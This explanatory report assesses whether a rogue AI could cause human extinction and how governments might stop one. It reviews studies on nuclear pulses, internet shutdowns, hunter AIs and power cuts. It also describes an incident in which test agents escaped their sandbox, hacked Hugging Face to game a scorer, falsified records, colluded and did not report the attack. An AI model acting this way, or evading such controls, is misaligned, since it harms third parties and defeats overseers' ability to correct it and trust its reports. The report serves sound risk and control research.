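Whether geoengineering could kill everyone depended on the method. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, even if an AI sped it up. Industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. The AI would need to produce a few hundred million tonnes of them, somewhat less than the world's annual plastic production, without international monitors stopping it. Kaveh's objection applies to a secret industry of that size, though an AI that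 already governed the major countries wouldn't need to keep it secret.

The team identified four things an AI would need in order to succeed:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

The team thinks an AI that lacked any of these would fail. The last is on the list because the collapse of society wouldn't kill everyone. Somebody or something would still have to hunt down the survivors once the workers who kept the power on were dead or in hiding. The robot figures therefore matter to RAND's conclusion as well. While there are few capable robots, an AI could kill an appalling number of people but would probably stop running before it could kill them all.

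### What dispersal protects

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on existential risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. RAND imagined an AI attacking a world that people still ran, but the Observatory imagines an AI that takes control first. It could then make some people kill others, as governments have done in many genocides with simple weapons. It could also take as long as it liked, since people who had lost control would probably never get it back.

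Some arithmetic shows how much the extra time matters. Suppose a catastrophe leaves 1,000 isolated communities, and an AI has a 99% chance of destroying each of them in a single attack. If those chances are independent, about ten communities survive, and the chance that none does is about one in 23,000, so dispersal is an excellent defence against a single attack. Now suppose the AI is much worse at finding people but can keep looking, and each year it finds and destroys half of the remaining communities. After ten years, about one is left. After twenty, the chance that any survives is about one in a thousand.

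The communities might grow, move or learn to hide better. The AI would have to keep its machines working for those twenty years, so the example applies only after it has become physically self-sufficient. But the example shows why RAND and the Observatory can both be right. A sudden attack would probably leave survivors, and an AI that ruled permanently and had robots could eventually kill them if it wanted to.

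An AI might not have to look for scattered communities to kill them. Davidson and his co-author calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, or more than 10,000 for every person alive, if each used as much energy as a human body. An AI that covered the land with solar panels and factories on anything like that scale would take away the farms and water those communities live on.

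Political control is much easier to lose because it depends on things far less dispersed than people. A government needs a capital, an army that obeys it, ports, a power grid and some way to pay for them. An AI that took over those in a few dozen countries could ignore every remote island and mountain village. The people there would be alive, and some might not notice the change for months, but they would have no way to retake the capitals.

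## Studies of stopping a rogue AI with nuclear pulses, network shutdowns and power cuts

A government that still ran its own country could try to stop a rogue AI by damaging its computers, cutting the links between them or turning off their electricity. People call all of these "pulling the plug", but they vary widely in difficulty and cost. One technician can switch off one server, but large AI systems run on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. A rogue AI might also have copied itself onto machines that nobody knows about.

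In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined the hardest version of the problem. The paper covers three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: high-altitude nuclear bursts, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that attacks the rogue AI. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how well they would work.

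Vermeer imagines an AI that has spread around the world or soon will, threatens a catastrophe, and can survive without people to maintain it. No current AI meets the last condition, and judging by the figures on robot production, probably none will for some years. An AI that still needed technicians and fuel deliveries would be much easier to defeat, since people might only have to hold it back until its machines stopped. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one datacentre, so his verdicts apply to a rogue AI that people discovered late.

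### Nuclear bursts at high altitude

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground sends out radiation that knocks electrons loose from the air, and the moving electrons produce an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse begins with an extremely fast burst that can induce damaging voltages in electronics and ends with a slower wave that can wreck power grids. Vermeer considers using the fast burst to destroy the AI's hardware. He treats the damage to the grid mainly as a drawback, though a blackout might hurt the AI too.

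At its strongest, the burst reaches about 50,000 volts per metre. That would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could be enough to destroy small components connected to it. A bigger bomb would barely strengthen the field, which stops growing once the explosion passes a certain size. A windowless building with metal siding lets in only a tenth of the field, which would leave about 50 volts in the same antenna, and Vermeer thinks large computing sites may be especially well shielded. The pulse might therefore do less harm to the datacentres than to the unshielded equipment that people depend on.

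The weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce the strongest field on the ground. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds three quarters of full strength only in the area directly below, which is about 100,000 square kilometres, or roughly the size of Iceland. The last row of the table extends Vermeer's calculation to all the world's land.

| Area to cover with a strong pulse | Detonations needed |
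|---|---|
| The United States without Alaska and Hawaii | 50 to 100 |
| A tenth of the world's land | about 150 |
| All of the world's land | about 1,500 |

The bursts would also have to come one after another, because the air needs an unknown time to recover from each. Munroe's hope that a few lucky strikes might finish off the machines looks very optimistic given these numbers. Past experience offers little guidance. 112.ua recounts that the United States set off a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific in 1962. But that is four times the greatest height at which a burst produces a full-strength pulse, and there were no datacentres then for the pulse to hit. Vermeer thinks nobody can find out what a pulse would do to modern electronics without causing one.

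A nuclear pulse is most practical when people know which buildings to aim at, because far fewer weapons would be enough. But that is also when they need it least, since they could cut the power to those buildings instead, which would do much less damage.

An even bigger problem is that other countries might strike back, because a wave of American missiles would look like a nuclear first strike unless the United States had convinced them of its intentions beforehand. The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it. It might do so if the AI had no robots, since people can live for a while without electricity and a computer can't run without it. But if the AI had shielded robots and backup copies, it would recover after people had destroyed their own power and communications. Vermeer concludes that all the necessary conditions are extremely unlikely to hold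 at once and that the pulse may not be a viable option.

### Shutting down the internet

Cutting off the internet could stop an AI from copying itself to new places and make it harder for distant copies to work together, though it wouldn't destroy the AI. Vermeer looks at three ways to cut off the internet, and people could try them all at once.

One is to attack the system that directs traffic. The internet consists of about 200,000 separate networks, which use the border gateway protocol to exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. If the small group of very large companies that runs the backbone withdrew all its lists at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, there is no official list of them, and monitoring systems might automatically undo the change. A newer, more secure version of the protocol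 relies on certificates from five regional registries, which would give a government fewer organisations to coerce. But few networks use it, and only 15% of network operators in a 2022 survey had even reviewed or tested it.

A government could also attack the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this is the easiest of the three options for the US government to arrange. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once the copies stored elsewhere had expired. But the directory exists because people find numbers hard to remember. An AI could store the numbers it needed, so the attack would harm people far more than it harmed the AI.

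The most thorough method is to disconnect cables. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. There are over 600 of them, including some still planned, and networks exchange traffic at more than 1,500 sites. Traffic is heavily concentrated at a few of these sites. By one estimate, between 50% and 70% of the world's internet traffic in 2016 passed through datacentres in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange sites and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. But he considers a complete disconnection physically impossible on any useful timescale, because satellites and companies' private cables would still work and thousands of people would have to unplug equipment at hundreds of sites.

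A partial shutdown could still be very useful, because a slow connection makes it much harder to copy a large model, such as one whose weights take up one terabyte.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |

Forcing the AI from the fastest links onto the slowest would make copying itself take a thousand times as long. It would do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating, since a page of instructions takes a fraction of a second to send even on the slowest links. A network shutdown is therefore most useful while the AI is still in a few places, and it would have to begin within minutes or hours.

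Shutting down the internet would be very disruptive, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the machinery of power and water companies all use it. People would also have to find and delete the remaining copies of the AI without the internet. Vermeer judges that attacks on routing and the directory may be feasible for a time, but that a capable AI might get around both. None of the three methods would eradicate the AI.

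### AI that hunts other AI

Vermeer's third option is to release narrow AI tools with little or no ability to act on goals of their own. One type, an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would behave like vermin. It would break into computers, copy itself and use up their processing power on useless calculations to leave less for the rogue. The other type would find and delete the rogue's copies.

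The hunter and the vermin would both need to be excellent hackers. Vermeer thinks this is reasonable to expect, because if a rogue AI can hack its way across the internet, somebody could presumably build a tool with the same skill. Controlling them is a harder problem. Waiting for human permission may make the hunter too slow to catch the rogue AI, but letting it act without permission might create another rogue. If the vermin had even a simple off switch, the rogue AI might find it and use it.

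The hunter AI, like other loyal AIs, would probably have more hardware than an escaped rogue, because its owners could give it whole datacentres. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or a network shutdown, but also considers them highly speculative.

He suggests using the hunters first, then the internet shutdown, and the nuclear pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the hunters, the most promising weapon, need working networks to reach their targets and working datacentres to run on. A government that panicked and shut down the internet first would be unable to use them.

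### The six steps of the Brown University paper

If an AI ran on identifiable hardware in one country, people could try cutting its electricity, which is much simpler than the methods above. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), a white paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether American authorities could do this in time. It concludes that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

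They place a power cut at the end of a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and most expensive.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the problem | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
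| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| 4. Shut down the datacentre | The datacentre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to cut every connection | Internet carriers, exchange sites and the building's operator | There are many companies to reach, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
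| 6. Cut the grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI moves to computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A mid-sized company licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it calls consulting fees. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version or the machines. The company notices nothing wrong because the AI gives it false logs.

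This is close to the middle case that critics consider unlikely, in which the AI is dangerous but still runs in a known place. The example makes that case easier to believe because the AI needs no remarkable abilities beyond hacking and lying. It also shows why the steps aren't independent, because a capable AI could deceive or blackmail the people responsible for several of them.

The paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the AI's machines, backup power on site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the machines is hard because many small, inconspicuous sites could run a rogue AI even if they could never have trained it.

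Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules of the grid make no provision for disconnecting an industrial site urgently, let alone because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Officials could probably get a court order eventually, but the AI might copy itself elsewhere first. In a day, an AI with a fast connection could copy a terabyte of weights about a hundred times.

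Backup power could keep the datacentre running after the utility cut it off. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which datacentres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup supplies. According to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, when a power line went down outside Washington, datacentres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power in about 30 seconds. That was twice as much as in a similar event in 2024, and more than all of OpenAI's computing used at the end of 2025. The grid took 11 minutes to settle. Suddenly cutting off a big cluster of datacentres could therefore disturb everyone's electricity without stopping the AI.

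The generators would need more fuel within days, and police could stop the fuel trucks. A power cut would therefore still work, though slowly, against an AI that couldn't copy itself. It would be faster to send someone into the building to turn off both power supplies by hand. This is physically possible, but the police would need the right to enter, and someone would have to know what to switch off.

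The paper's conclusions cover American authority over places in the United States where leading American models run, not cooperation between countries. They apply only to an AI that can't quickly set itself up elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues say that some AI agents seem able to transfer to almost any device, in which case cutting the power is unlikely to work at all. They also allow that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake. The paper is therefore good evidence that the United States is unprepared for a moderately dangerous AI, but poor evidence about an open war, because nobody would then wait for a court's approval.

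### RAND's exercise with American officials

Officials also have to decide that an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes how people handled this in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise. RAND ran four two-hour sessions over two months, beginning in the spring of 2025. Each had different participants playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

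Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts.

Each session began with a scenario in which a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was behind the attack. After the participants discussed what to recommend, the organisers moved the scenario forward by a week. By then, investigators had established that AI agents were acting without anyone's control. The agents had spread through systems worldwide, were taking over factories and had not communicated with anyone.

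Before the participants knew this, their choices depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example near Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks |

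They thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its deep cooperation at the same time. A country that wrongly blamed China for an AI's attack might start a war with the government whose help it most needed, and a strategic AI would have an obvious reason to plant evidence against China.

Whoever was responsible, participants thought it made sense to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate datacentres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how turning them off would affect the public. Many of the robots might be imported, so officials would also need help from foreign manufacturers.

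Once they knew the attacker was an AI, every group wanted to strike back but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected datacentre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who also co-authored the exercise, published his doubts about such weapons the following month. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks that officials needed to coordinate any response. People in two groups argued over whether the government should encourage citizens to smash dangerous machines themselves. Some thought the threat might call for it, while others feared that people would destroy equipment they needed.

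Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. This is weak evidence about whether the AI would win, because RAND had written the worldwide spread into the story and nobody tested whether any countermeasure worked. The exercise is better evidence about how people would make decisions in such a crisis. Experienced people wanted to identify the attacker before acting, and in the story the AI used that week to spread.

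### When an incident becomes an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an earlier RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), suggests that governments might lose time even if they didn't have to work out who was attacking. It found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety frameworks differ on when to raise the alarm, and governments have no common way to analyse the risk. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, because people can change and run them with hardly any oversight.

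Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. They recommend shared definitions and warning signs, mandatory reporting, whistleblower protections, records of who has large amounts of computing power, and regular drills.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels for policymakers. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This might make it easier for a Chinese official to treat a rogue AI as an emergency, but it doesn't mean Beijing could stop one quickly.

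Reporting deadlines matter as much as definitions. One proposal in Congress, described by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would require incidents to be reported to a federal department within seven days. That is reasonable for studying accidents but far too slow for stopping a spreading AI. In RAND's exercise, the situation went from an unexplained attack to a worldwide crisis in seven days.

### Whether law and delay would give way

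Proponents can reply that frightened governments do remarkable things. On 11 September 2001, American officials closed the country's airspace and got about 4,500 aircraft onto the ground in under three hours, which nobody had done before. If people were dying and everyone knew which datacentre was responsible, it seems very unlikely that unclear law would stop a utility from cutting the power.

This seems right about an obvious emergency, and Colgan and colleagues say much the same. But the air traffic controllers faced a visible threat, had clear authority over the pilots and could speak to them by radio. A rogue AI that falsified its logs might leave officials arguing about whether anything was wrong, and they would still have to follow the law while they were unsure. Legal delay is therefore most dangerous early on, when a shutdown would be least disruptive.

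Proponents' second reply is that people could fix most of the gaps in advance. The electricity system already offers some examples. Texas lawmakers ordered standards for disconnecting large users in an emergency, to avoid another deadly blackout like the one in the 2021 winter storm, according to Value the Markets' *US electric grids under pressure from energy-hungry data centers are changing strategy*. In the summer of 2026, the Energy Department used emergency powers to prepare for heatwaves. Spotlight PA (2026) counted six such authorisations between May and July for two grid operators that together cover parts of 30 states, though the operators had not yet needed them.

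These measures show that officials can act quickly on a danger they understand, but they were meant to save electricity for homes. Hale's *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (2026) reports that the government told datacentres to run on their own generators, which is how a rogue AI would survive a power cut. An order to stop an AI would have to cover both grid power and backup generators.

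Congress has considered a more direct solution, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make leading AI companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use, according to Stan's *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (2026). Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Unlike a court, an automatic system could act within the minutes that an AI needs to copy itself.

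The company's switch might not reach a copy on somebody else's machines, which is the problem at the third step of Brown's ladder. Colgan and colleagues also think current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that building in a switch would be dangerous. The headline is surely exaggerated, but a switch that stops every major AI would be a valuable target for a hostile state, or for a rogue AI that wanted to turn off the loyal ones.

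### What physics prevents and what institutions prevent

Some of the obstacles in these studies come from physics and existing engineering, while others exist only because nobody has passed a law or agreed on a plan.

| Obstacle | Type | What people could do in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Walls protect chips from a nuclear pulse | Physical | Very little |
| Each burst covers a small area | Physical | Very little |
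| Other countries might mistake the bursts for an attack | Institutional | Agree on warnings, though trust would be hard to arrange |
| The internet has many spare routes | Engineering | Build fast disconnection into the largest exchange sites |
| Generators keep datacentres running | Engineering | Install a manual switch that stops both supplies |
| The law gives nobody power to act fast | Institutional | Pass a law and rehearse using it |
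| Officials can't agree that there is an emergency | Mostly institutional | Set thresholds and improve detection |
| Copies may be on unknown machines | Physical | Keep track of large computing sites, and accept that small ones will escape notice |

The institutional and engineering obstacles mostly affect the early stage, when the AI runs in a few known places, and governments could remove many of them at a modest cost. The physical obstacles matter most after the AI has spread, and preparation helps much less with those. The claim that people could shut down the AI is therefore quite strong if they have prepared for it and catch it early, but gets much weaker with every copy they can't find.

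Gruetzemacher (2026), who also reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND, argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that people don't need to outsmart a superintelligence if they build systems around physical and mathematical limits it can't overcome. One example is a power station with a shutdown lever that only a person can pull. Another is a robot whose hardware refuses any command without a cryptographic key. An AI could still try to trick the person with the lever or the key, but it would have to rely on persuasion, which might fail or expose it.

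He also distinguishes hostile AIs from accidents, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow. For accidents he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading when the stock market falls sharply, which governments could install now with little political difficulty. A hostile AI would adapt to a fixed rule, so he proposes a series of increasingly severe responses. The mildest are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The most severe, shutting down power and factories, would do catastrophic harm to the public in order to prevent something worse.

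Leaders are more likely to order a severe shutdown if they know that people can live through it. Gruetzemacher therefore counts food reserves, medicine supplies and spare power capacity as defences against a misaligned AI, and thinks they might even help to deter it. A country that can manage for two weeks without its datacentres can credibly threaten to shut them down. Discussions of weapons tend to overlook these preparations.

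Countries seem to be moving the other way. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that companies are adopting it faster than anyone can protect against the risks. *Securing the Stack* (American Security Project, 2026) calls keeping the computers running a national security priority, because an interruption could put vital functions at risk. Backup generators and spare connections help protect datacentres from storms and sabotage, but they also make it harder for a government to turn off the datacentres in its own country.

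Turning the power back on could be dangerous too. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when people relax the restrictions. People would have to find those copies first or keep the networks down, while the shutdown did more harm each week.

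## What AI systems have shown in tests and incidents

By the end of 2026, researchers had measured how well AI systems could break into networks, finish long tasks and control robots. Several AI companies had also reported agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) acting outside their developers' control.

### Breaking into a protected network

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network that this British government body has built to test AI hackers. The network has strong security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in, so a model has to find unintended weaknesses.

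*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's best models, broke into a network without human help in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

AI models had improved very fast at attacking computer networks. The best result the AI Security Institute had reported by April 2026 was on a small, weakly defended network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

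Some conditions of the Zero Energy test favoured the models. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The missing safeguards make the test a poorer guide to what a criminal could do with the public version, but they matter less for a rogue AI, which might be running without them. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation, because a good security team might notice an intruder within five hours and disconnect it. The test therefore shows that the models can find a way in, but not that they can do it unnoticed.

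Twelve successes on one network are also weak evidence of how many other networks a model could compromise. Even on Zero Energy, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clearer limits by setting models challenges on real software and hardware.

| Difficulty of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
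|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for an AI. But neither model solved an elite challenge, and the systems that matter most in a war may be closer to that level of difficulty.

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. The institute thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

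These tests measure much the same skills that an AI would need for the early steps in Morgan S's attack graph, which take place inside the AI's own company. None of this makes a tank or a rifle easier to hack.

### What the agents did to Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

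Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and many of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They found ways to leave each other messages and get onto the internet, then looked for help with cheating.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the incident on its premises for six days. One was Ajeya Cotra, who had warned about armies coming to depend on AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

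The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed some internal data, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the company's public models and datasets. In a separate series of attacks, agents gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

They were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them on tasks they couldn't solve. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but thought the scorer would check how they got them. It didn't, so the break-in gained them nothing.

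Scientific American quotes Alan Woodward, a computer security expert, who denies that this was "really running amok". He has a point about motive, because the agents were pursuing a test score rather than power. But they acted outside the control of the people responsible for them, and what they did is evidence of their abilities regardless of motive.

It also partly fills the gap left by the Zero Energy test, because Hugging Face is a real company with real defenders. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Hundreds of agents working together may therefore be much more dangerous than the same model working alone.

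### How people noticed and stopped them

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI to agents misusing an internal system | Decided that the test didn't need to stop |
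| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over that system | Took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged an intruder | Removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and announced the attack |
| 19 July | Another security alert at OpenAI | Stopped the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |
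| 23–25 July | OpenAI's investigation continued | Shut down the related models, then stopped all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI stopped the tests nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. The attack on Hugging Face had mostly died down before then, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators.

OpenAI has monitoring programs that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, so the delay had little to do with clever hiding. The incident supports Kraus's view that cheap monitoring could catch a plot, though it also bears out his critics' fear that people would explain away the early signs. Test results may give less warning than monitoring, since recent models often suspect they are being tested, according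 to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it ended the tests and secured the model's weights. It needed none of the drastic measures that Vermeer studied, because the agents were running on its own computers. But on 29 July, six days after staff had reported the whole model family shut down, it found another version still running. A company that can overlook a model on its own computers would have far more trouble finding copies on other people's.

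The agents had eleven days between 8 July and the alert on 19 July. A rogue AI with access to its own weights could have used that time to copy them elsewhere, since an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer a terabyte about twelve times in eleven days. These agents were trying to improve their scores, however, and such large transfers might have set off an alarm sooner.

Future agents might also be harder to investigate. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they studied had falsified parts of them. The agents did this to fool the scorer rather than people, and the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. But investigators rely on the same records, and the researchers couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler changes.

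### Cooperation among the agents

The incident is the best evidence so far on whether copies of an AI would work together. The agents divided the work, assigned each other jobs and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that none of the roughly 1,200 agents told OpenAI about the attack, and only a handful considered doing so. A human conspiracy of that size would almost certainly leak. If 1,200 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be about 1 in 170,000. Copies of one model don't make independent decisions, so adding more of them may hardly increase the risk that one informs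 on the rest. One agent saw that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue."

Their cooperation was far from perfect. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part on the grounds that the attack was wrong, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. The conditions also favored cooperation, since OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams and the agents all had a reason to fool the same scorer. They might have cooperated much less if they had been competing.

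Two different models took part, which slightly supports Finnveden's worry that AIs might collude against people. But one company had trained both, so the incident is weaker evidence of what rival companies' AIs would do.

Loyal AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. It then had to run GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. Defensive AI may be less useful in an emergency if nobody has checked in advance that it will do the work.

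Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Demski's concern about AIs with shared flaws therefore applies to AIs used in investigations as well as in armies.

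After OpenAI lost control of its agents, Anthropic and Meta reported that their own systems had also gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. At the AI Security Institute, agents with internet access went beyond their task and took action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its testing by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

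OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot". In August it said it had paused some training to improve security and was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. Yudkowsky and Soares had doubted that companies would learn from such failures, and OpenAI's response was more serious than they might have expected. But the pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

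### How long a task an AI can finish

Taking over the world would require much longer plans than breaking into one company. METR measures an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

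A working year is about 2,000 hours, or a little over six doublings from 27 hours. If the trend continued, AI would reach tasks of that length in the autumn of 2028. This is a simple extrapolation, and the most recent tasks aren't the same as the earlier ones.

Succeeding half the time isn't good enough for a long plan in which every step has to work, unless the AI can notice its mistakes and try again. People do this when they write software, but it is harder when a mistake alerts the police.

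METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the results up to 27 hours come from tasks whose answers researchers can check. The tasks don't measure whether an AI can keep a secret for months or win over a government. On the other hand, they measure how much one AI can do by itself. OpenAI's agents left notes that let others continue their work, so a group might carry out a plan much longer than any member's time horizon.

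### Robots in factories and simulations

AI systems are less capable at physical work, but they are improving at that too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

That may be good enough for packing parts, where somebody can pick up whatever the robot drops. It would be a serious problem for a robot repairing a power station by itself. If each step had a 96% chance of going right, a 20-step repair would have only a 44% chance of going right the first time. The trial also took place in a factory that people had built and maintained, so it didn't test whether robots could keep the factory running.

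In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulation leaves out worn joints and many other problems with real machines, but the result gives some support to Binder's argument that an AI able to do remote jobs could also operate a robot.

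### Which claims have weakened

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. The report defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it. It judged that current AI systems lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision.

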